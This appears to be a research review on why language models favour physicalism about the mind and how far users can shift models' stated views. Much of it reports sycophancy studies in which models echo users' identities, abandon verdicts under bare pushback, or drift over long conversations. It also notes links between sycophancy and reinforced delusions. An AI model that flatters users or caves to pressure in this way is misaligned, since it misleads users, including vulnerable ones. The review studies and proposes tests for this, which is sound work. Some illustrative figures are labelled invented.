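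A developer who wanted to remove a slant would also have to choose the right training method. Liu and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a balanced set of answers restored even treatment of the two groups, whatever slant it had started with. When they instead trained it to prefer one answer over another, a balanced set left its slant nearly unchanged, and they needed a set that clearly favoured the other side to cancel a strong slant.

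### Safety training, helpfulness training and the supernatural

None of these experiments included questions about metaphysics. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) came closer by giving models two psychology questionnaires. One includes a scale called *Alive*, which measures whether someone sees the world as animate and intentional or as mechanical and indifferent. Idealists and panpsychists would probably score higher on this scale than most physicalists, though it doesn't measure physicalism.

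The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on this scale. The post-trained version scored below that range, close to eight newer models from six developers. Both versions learned from the same original text, so that text alone can't explain the lower score.

The pretrained model may have scored like a human without having a human-like outlook, though. Random answers would average 2.5 on the 0-to-5 scale, which is within one standard deviation of the human average (about 1.9 to 4.2). Either way, the model leaned towards seeing the world as mechanical only after post-training.

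Lopez-Sola and colleagues suspect that the cause is the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harm. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) report evidence consistent with this in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. When they counteracted the effects of safety training inside three small open models, the models expressed more belief in God and the supernatural, and attributed more of a mind to animals. A second intervention, which made the models more likely to say they were conscious, had the same effects, roughly twice as large. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the models' average answer about life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61.

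Training a model not to claim consciousness may also make it less willing to accept souls, spirits and an afterlife. This could plausibly lead it to give physicalist answers for reasons unrelated to the arguments about physicalism. The second intervention restored human beliefs, but it also led the models to attribute minds too widely. The altered models gave technology a mind rating of 6.8 out of 10, compared with 1.9 from people, and rated animals, natural objects and humans at about 7. They seem to have partly lost the ability to distinguish things with minds from things without them.

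Training for helpfulness alone may have the opposite effect. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* discusses a 2022 study by Anthropic and others, in which researchers rewarded models for being helpful but left out the usual training against harm. The models became more willing to endorse nearly every view, including both Christianity and atheism, but the increase was larger for Eastern religions than for Abrahamic ones, and perhaps larger for religion than for atheism. The post suggests that the judges were rewarding kind and helpful replies, not trying to promote Buddhism, and that the models learned to answer every question, including those about religion, as a kind and helpful person would.

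The blog admits this is a guess, but it could also apply to views about the mind. Today's assistants have to be careful and well informed, not just kind, and a model may associate those traits with someone who trusts science and doubts that the soul exists. It doesn't seem to associate them with philosophers. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues began the prompt with "You are a philosopher", models moved towards the view that reality is spiritual, even though more philosophers accept physicalism than reject it. A researcher could test the guess by asking a model how various characters would answer the PhilPapers questions and checking whose answers are closest to the model's own.

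### Different companies, similar answers

If each company's post-training had its own effect, models from different companies should disagree, and they do, but not by much. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' second questionnaire covers 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and reality. All eight models gave the same verdict every time on 53 of them. Two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models, so switching to another company's model adds only nine points of disagreement.

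All eight models accepted some views that a strict physicalist would not, such as that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. They disagreed on other questions, including whether morality has a transcendent source and whether the world works mechanically. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, the two Chinese models, endorsed collectivism. This may reflect where their developers work, but two models are too few to show it, and collectivism is a social value rather than a view about what exists.

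The four models in the Opper poll also split by company. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered that free will is real, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that it isn't. Much of this disagreement is about what "free will" means. GPT-5.5 answered that free will requires only actions that flow from a person's own motives and reasoning. Gemini defined "true" free will as uncaused and concluded that it can't exist in a deterministic universe, which is compatible with GPT-5.5's answer. If companies' models default to different definitions, they could easily appear to disagree about metaphysics.

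David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a variety of models. In Northeastern University's account, he suggests that their stances may come from training data and from system prompts, the standing instructions a company adds before a user's message. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found the agreement without using system prompts, so these can't be essential to it.

Models may also get their leanings from other models, because developers often train a new model on an older one's answers. Liu and colleagues had slanted models answer ordinary questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models, including those from other developers, picked up the slant, although none of the questions asked for an opinion. Nobody seems to have tested whether metaphysical views spread this way, but if physicalism does, forty models could have inherited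 it from a few earlier ones.

There is even less evidence about whether the language of a question affects a model's answer, because the polls of models on the PhilPapers questions used English. A model that also learned about the mind from Hindi or Arabic text might answer differently in those languages. Translation would complicate the test. The Chinese word *xin*, for example, means both heart and mind, so a model may answer differently when asked whether the *xin* is physical, even if its view is the same.

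### Reasoning from "as an AI"

In the Qualia Garden poll, the largest one, many models gave functionalism's fit with AI as a reason to accept it. In full, the argument is that the model is an information-processing system, functionalism describes such systems well, and functionalism is therefore the best theory of consciousness.

Functionalism doesn't follow from the fact that a language model's states are best defined by what they do. A dualist can accept that fact and add that this is why the model has no consciousness. An artificial heart is good evidence that a heart doesn't have to be made of muscle, because doctors can check that it pumps blood. An AI would be similar evidence about minds if someone could check that it was conscious. Without such a check, the reason for thinking that the AI could have a mind is functionalism itself, so using the AI to support functionalism is circular.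 The argument is even weaker for a model that denies being conscious, because by its own account it isn't an example of what functionalism is meant to explain.

The first step is also doubtful evidence, because developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways. A model trained to call itself an information-processing system would do so whether or not functionalism was true, so its self-description supports neither side. The models that Kim and colleagues tested gave themselves almost the same mind rating as they gave chatbots in general (2.2 and 2.4 out of 10), which suggests they were applying a general view of chatbots instead of reporting something only they could observe.

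Training a model to describe itself in a certain way could still influence what it says about minds in general. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports shifts of 14 to 23 points in six open models on kinds of test item left out of the training. The shifts hardly changed when the researchers removed the test items most similar to the training examples. A developer who trains a model to say "I only process information" may therefore be unintentionally teaching it a theory about minds.

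Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the prompt "You are an AI agent" changed few of the models' answers, but the models had probably been answering as AIs already. Comparing models that had learned different self-descriptions would better test whether a model's self-description affects its answers.

### Perhaps the arguments for physicalism are better

Agreement among models need not be a sign of bias, just as it isn't when ten mathematicians agree that there is no largest prime number. Models might favour physicalism because the case for it is stronger, and they might agree more than philosophers do because they have read more and have no careers or published books to protect. In the polls, the models that rejected physicalism were mostly small and weak. We would expect this if better reasoning leads to physicalism, but also if small models had absorbed less of their training.

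Even if the arguments for physicalism were only slightly stronger, every model could pick it. But when asked for a probability, the models should then rate physicalism only slightly more likely than the alternatives. If they instead put it at 95%, stronger arguments become a less believable explanation for their agreement, because those arguments would have to be close to decisive and about a quarter of specialists in the philosophy of mind would have failed to notice.

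Even if the models turned out to give physicalist answers because safety training biased them, physicalism might still be correct, but their agreement would no longer be a reason to think so.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could train a family of models that differ in one respect at a time.

| What to vary | Versions to compare | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
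| Training text | With and without the biomedical papers | The models differ before post-training |
| Rewards | Helpfulness only; safety only; mathematics problems only | Models with the same pretrained start come to differ |
| Self-description | Denies having experience; is unsure; doesn't mention it | Answers about functionalism and the soul change with it |

Testing every combination requires 18 models, or 54 if the researchers train each one three times to rule out chance. After every stage of training, each model would answer the same questions about the mind and free will and assign a probability to each view. The researchers would ask the questions in several wordings and languages, at least a hundred times each. They would also have each model assess arguments they had secretly made faulty, to test whether its verdicts depend on the reasoning.

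Researchers have already used or proposed parts of this design. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares models that began as the same pretrained model but had different post-training, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose giving their questionnaire to open models after each stage of training. The main obstacle is model size. University researchers can afford to train dozens of small models, but small models follow philosophical arguments badly, and only a few companies could run the experiment on models that follow them well.

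The explanation that the arguments persuade capable models makes the riskiest prediction. If it is right, all 18 versions should end up favouring physicalism, including those whose training text, rewards and self-description don't push them towards it.

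## How far users can change a model's stated view

Training gives a model its stated leaning, but a user can sometimes change it with one sentence. David Freeborn, who gave models the PhilPapers Survey, warns in Northeastern University's account that their answers "may shift under conversational pressure". A model's tendency to agree with the view a user has shown is called *sycophancy*, and researchers have measured it with PhilPapers questions since 2022.

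Users can change a model's stated view in at least four ways. They can say what they believe, keep disagreeing, offer a good argument, or talk for so long that the conversation drifts. Of these, only a good argument gives a reason to think differently about the mind.

### Users who introduce themselves

Ethan Perez and colleagues designed the standard test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had a language model write short biographies of imaginary people with opinions on philosophy, politics or language technology. Each person then asks a question that the biography has already answered. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) describes the philosophy set as 109 topics combined with nine identities.

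*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one of these prompts. In it, Laura Stanford, a philosopher from Indiana who likes hiking and the piano, says that propositions (roughly, what sentences express) are simple entities. She then asks for the model's view and lists five options. A model that answers "simple entities" to her, but not to a user it knows nothing about, is following her opinion.

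Perez and colleagues tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to Astral Codex Ten, the smallest models couldn't infer which answer the user wanted to hear, and agreement with the user began to rise at around 10 billion parameters. Further training on human feedback made little difference. The cues to users' views were obvious, with more than 80% of the imaginary conservatives in the political set named John Smith or Tom Smith.

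Those models are now of historical interest only, but Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10.0%. When the researchers removed the biographies, the models no longer favoured the answers those users would have wanted, so the biographies were causing the agreement.

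The models even agreed with a mathematics professor who believed that 1 + 1 = 956446, although nearly all of them rejected such sums when no user had endorsed them. Wei and colleagues tried to correct this with artificial training examples. In each one, an imaginary professor agrees or disagrees with a simple claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the right answer doesn't depend on what the professor thinks. They left out claims the model couldn't already judge, because those would only have taught it to guess.

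After this training, all but the smallest model rejected the false sums almost every time. On questions of opinion, the models repeated the user's view only 4.7 to 10.0% less often, and the improvement was smaller on philosophy and politics than on language technology. This may be partly because the artificial examples looked most like the language technology questions. The training also teaches a model to favor what it has learned over the user's opinion, which helps less with questions about propositions or the mind, where the model has no settled answer.

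The problem persists in newer small models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked three open models the same questions after each stage of training. The table shows how often the models sided with the user on the PhilPapers questions.

| Model | After pretraining | After training on example replies | After training on preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
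| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 77.7% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 74.1% | 88.9% | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 75.9% | 77.2% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

Yang, Zehr and colleagues conclude that preference training, which is usually blamed for sycophancy, is not its main cause, because most of the sycophancy is present before that training begins. This holds for two of the three models here. In Tülu 3, however, training on example replies added about one point of sycophancy on philosophy, while preference training added 13.

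These percentages probably overstate how far users change the models' stated views. The researchers discarded replies that took no clear side, which left fewer than 1,000 replies per run for Tülu 3 and more than 1,400 for OLMo 3 on the same questions. Tülu 3 must therefore have avoided taking a side in at least three in ten replies, and counting those would cut its agreement rate from 92% to 64% at most. The researchers also reported no results without the biographies, so the percentages may include agreement that required no change of view, as when a model that already favours physicalism answers a physicalist.

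Telling a model not to be sycophantic helps only a little. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tried eight sets of standing instructions, one with explicit warnings against sycophancy, on questions from all three Perez sets. Under the best instructions, GPT-4o mini still sided with the user 89.0% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 77.2% of the time. Training worked no better. Their most successful version, which included firm replies to sycophancy prompts, raised the share of answers in which Llama went against the user from 3.7% to 9.6%.

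Nobody seems to have published this test for the most capable current models on the PhilPapers questions alone. These models are much better than the ones above, so their rates could be much lower.

### How much a user's opinion is worth

Suppose a model chooses physicalism 86% of the time when the user has expressed no view, 40% when the user says they are an idealist, and 97% when the user says they are a physicalist. (These numbers are invented.) The idealist and the physicalist ask the same question, so the difference of 57 percentage points comes only from how they introduced themselves.

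It might be reasonable for the model to change its view somewhat, since another person's opinion can be evidence. If the percentages are treated as the model's confidence in physicalism, the odds in favour fall from about 6.1 to 1 (86%) to 0.67 to 1 (40%) when the user introduces themselves as an idealist, so they are divided by about nine. By the arithmetic of the jury theorem, that would be justified only if people like this user were right about such questions 90% of the time. If they were right 51% of the time, the model should drop from 86% to about 85.5%.

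Even that small drop may be too much. The model's training data already shows that idealists exist and roughly how many philosophers agree with them, so one idealist user adds almost no new information. A user with unusual expertise is an exception, but that expertise should matter equally whichever side the user takes.

A single average would hide how much users change the model's answer. If 60% of users declared themselves physicalists, 10% idealists and 30% neither, the model would choose physicalism 88% of the time overall. A developer who looked only at that figure would think users had hardly any effect.

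### Disagreement without an argument

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions with right answers, models changed 4 to 11% of their answers when the user only asked "Are you sure?", which gives no reason to doubt an answer. They changed 15 to 34% when the user asserted something false.

A model's answers vary even when the user applies no pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* placed a verdict in a model's earlier turn and then had the user say something neutral. An early version of OLMo 3 abandoned the verdict 46% of the time. Researchers measuring the effect of pressure therefore have to subtract the changes that happen without it.

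Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven leading models whether the actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong, then replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, while others only challenged the model's answer. When the user stated a contrary opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without pushback. A mild challenge added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, adding 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the contrary opinion. Across the models, the effect of one kind of line was almost no help in predicting the effect of the other.

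A contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's own answers had been divided than on those where it had always given the same answer. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's answers were most divided, the effect was 91.7 points, compared with 25.5 across all the stories. Claude Opus 5 hardly moved on any of them, so a model can stay steady under this kind of pressure.

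If this carries over to metaphysics, users should find it harder to talk a model out of physicalism, which most models choose very consistently, than out of an answer that varies from run to run. But users may still be able to change a consistent answer, since a contrary opinion also moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on stories where its answer had never varied.

The type of question matters even more. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), users pushed an answer on eight current models for three turns in a row. The table shows how often the models ended up endorsing that answer, excluding conversations in which they had endorsed it from the start.

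| Type of question | Ended up endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes several clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The researchers explain the pattern by how hard a claim is to check and whether developers have trained the model not to endorse it. Physicalism isn't in the table, and it is hard to say where it would go. A model can't look up whether the mind is physical, as it could an established fact. The rate might be close to the 13% for policies if training in political neutrality extends to metaphysics, or it could be much closer to 77% if the model treats a view of the soul as a personal matter for the user. The rate may differ between companies' models and even between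 questions.

The way users argued made little difference. Simply repeating a view changed the model's stated view in 15.0% of conversations, and adding an appeal to authority, a false dilemma or an emotional plea worked slightly less often. Saying "I'm sure it's idealism" a fourth time gives no more information about the mind than saying it once, so a good reasoner should respond the same way each time.

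Models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. When the researchers let two of the models reason for as long as possible, neither conceded on any of the puzzles. This is encouraging for independent reasoning, but the extra reasoning worked by letting the models find and check the answer, which they can't do when the question is whether idealism is true.

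Pressure from a group is harder to judge. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) had models discuss moral questions in groups of four. When the other three all disagreed with it, a more capable model gave up its position 41.5% of the time, and a less capable one 91.5%. Some of these changes could be sensible if the other three reached their views independently, but not if they are models with much the same training.

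### Separating arguments from pressure

A reasoner should change its mind when it hears a good argument that it hadn't considered. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models' positions on political claims changed significantly when the prompt included arguments for or against those claims. A good reasoner would behave this way, but so would a model that went along with whatever it had just read.

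Researchers can tell these apart by applying the same pressure with a good argument, a bad argument and no argument. The invented numbers below show how often two models choose physicalism after a user replies to their first answer.

| The user's reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Please answer again" | 85% | 84% |
| "I disagree" | 84% | 55% |
| "I disagree", with a flawed argument for dualism | 83% | 41% |
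| "I disagree", with a good argument for dualism | 62% | 40% |

Model A moved 23 points in response to the good argument and 2 in response to the flawed one. Model B moved 44 and 43 points, so the quality of the argument made almost no difference to how far it moved. A test that used only the good argument would miss this and suggest that Model B was more open to reason.

The two arguments should be equally long and equally confident in tone, and differ only in a single step that makes one of them invalid. That way, no one has to decide whether dualism is true. The arguments should also be new. If the zombie argument appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, the model's stated view already reflects it. The model isn't being stubborn if that view doesn't change when a user repeats the argument.

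The experiment also needs to include good and flawed arguments for physicalism. A model might examine dualist arguments carefully but accept physicalist ones uncritically because it already agrees with their conclusion. A model that starts at 86% has little room to move up, so it would be better to ask for its confidence or choose a question on which it is less decided.

Even a model that keeps its view under pressure may not be doing so for good reasons. Huang and Zhang tested whether models resisted better when their earlier turn included a justification as well as a verdict. The justification helped slightly on average. Much of the benefit remained when they replaced it with text of the same length that contained a claim of careful deliberation but no argument.

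### Conversations that drift

In a long conversation, a model's view can change without anyone trying to change it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, report a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's answers on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' behaviour also changed in tasks where each choice of tool reflected a particular belief.

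Some of the change in a model's stated view may be legitimate, because a text from the opposing side can contain good arguments. An experimenter could test for other causes by having the model read equally long texts on an unrelated subject, or the same texts with the arguments removed. If the model's view of the mind still changed, the arguments couldn't be the reason.

Models can also drift towards mysticism. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes open-ended conversations between two copies of the model. These conversations tended to turn to consciousness, and then to gratitude, cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, a pattern researchers call the "spiritual bliss attractor". Talk of cosmic unity is closer to idealism, or to the view that the world as a whole has a mind, than to the physicalism that Claude models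 choose in the polls.

Each copy of Claude was replying to a partner as agreeable as itself, and nobody was there to object. If each reply is slightly warmer and grander than the last, thirty replies can take the conversation far from where it started, although none of them gives a reason to think that reality is mental. The conversation therefore doesn't show that Claude was already an idealist. A useful comparison would be to have one copy play a polite sceptic and see whether the conversation still ends in the same place.

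The same process is more worrying when the model is talking to a person. Yang, Zehr and colleagues note that people have linked sycophancy to reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and that such cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. Individual cases can't show how often this happens, or how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. But they show why it is not always harmless for a model to agree with a user's grand theory of reality.

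Belief in idealism isn't a symptom of mental illness, and it isn't wrong for a model to tell a user that the arguments for idealism are promising. It is a problem if the model expresses more confidence only because the user is more excited. Someone who believes that the universe has chosen them to reveal its hidden mind may take the model's agreement for independent confirmation, when the model is mostly repeating their own view. Developers could test for this by taking a claim the user makes late in a long conversation and giving it to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. If that copy expresses serious doubts and the original expresses none, the original's agreement is probably a product of the conversation and not of the model's own judgement.

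### What this means for the three proposals

A model meant to match philosophers' views can pass an audit of its average answers even if those answers shift toward each user's own view. Of the philosophers who took a side on the mind, 61.8% chose physicalism. The model in the earlier example chooses it 40% of the time with idealists and 97% with physicalists. If about 61% of its users were declared idealists and the rest declared physicalists, its average would be 62%, close to the philosophers' figure. Yet the idealists would mostly hear that the mind isn't physical, and the physicalists would almost always hear that it is. An auditor should therefore check the distribution of answers separately for each kind of user.

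A model's answer is probably hardest for users to change when it matches philosophers only by reporting the survey's results. It is an established fact that 51.9% of surveyed philosophers favoured physicalism, and models very rarely abandon established facts. An argument that the philosophers are wrong gives the model no reason to change the figure.

Models' initial reluctance to take a position often doesn't last. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 five-turn conversations and found that the model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5%. When users asked directly for an opinion, models typically began by explaining that an AI has no personal opinions, then gradually abandoned that stance. The most common changes were from neutral to agreeing with the claim (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreeing with it (63).

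A reticent model that behaved like this would give its view only to the most persistent users, and might just be repeating their own view. It would do better to state its leaning when first asked, or to decline the fifth request as it did the first. Users can help by asking whether the mind is physical without saying which answer they hope for. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues give the same advice for questions in general.

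The problem is hardest for a model that reasons independently, because it can't solve it by ignoring the user. Wei and colleagues' training examples taught models that a professor's opinion doesn't affect whether a claim is true. A model that overgeneralized this might also dismiss the professor's arguments. Training would need pairs of examples in which the same user pushes equally hard for the same conclusion, once with a sound new argument and once with a flawed one, and would need to reward the model for responding differently.

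A developer could also require the model to say, whenever it changes its view, which premise it now finds more or less plausible and why. A model that has only given in to the user could make up an explanation, so the developer should test the stated reason on a fresh copy that hasn't seen the conversation. If the copy's view shifts about as far, the reason may well explain the original change, but if it doesn't shift, the model probably gave in.
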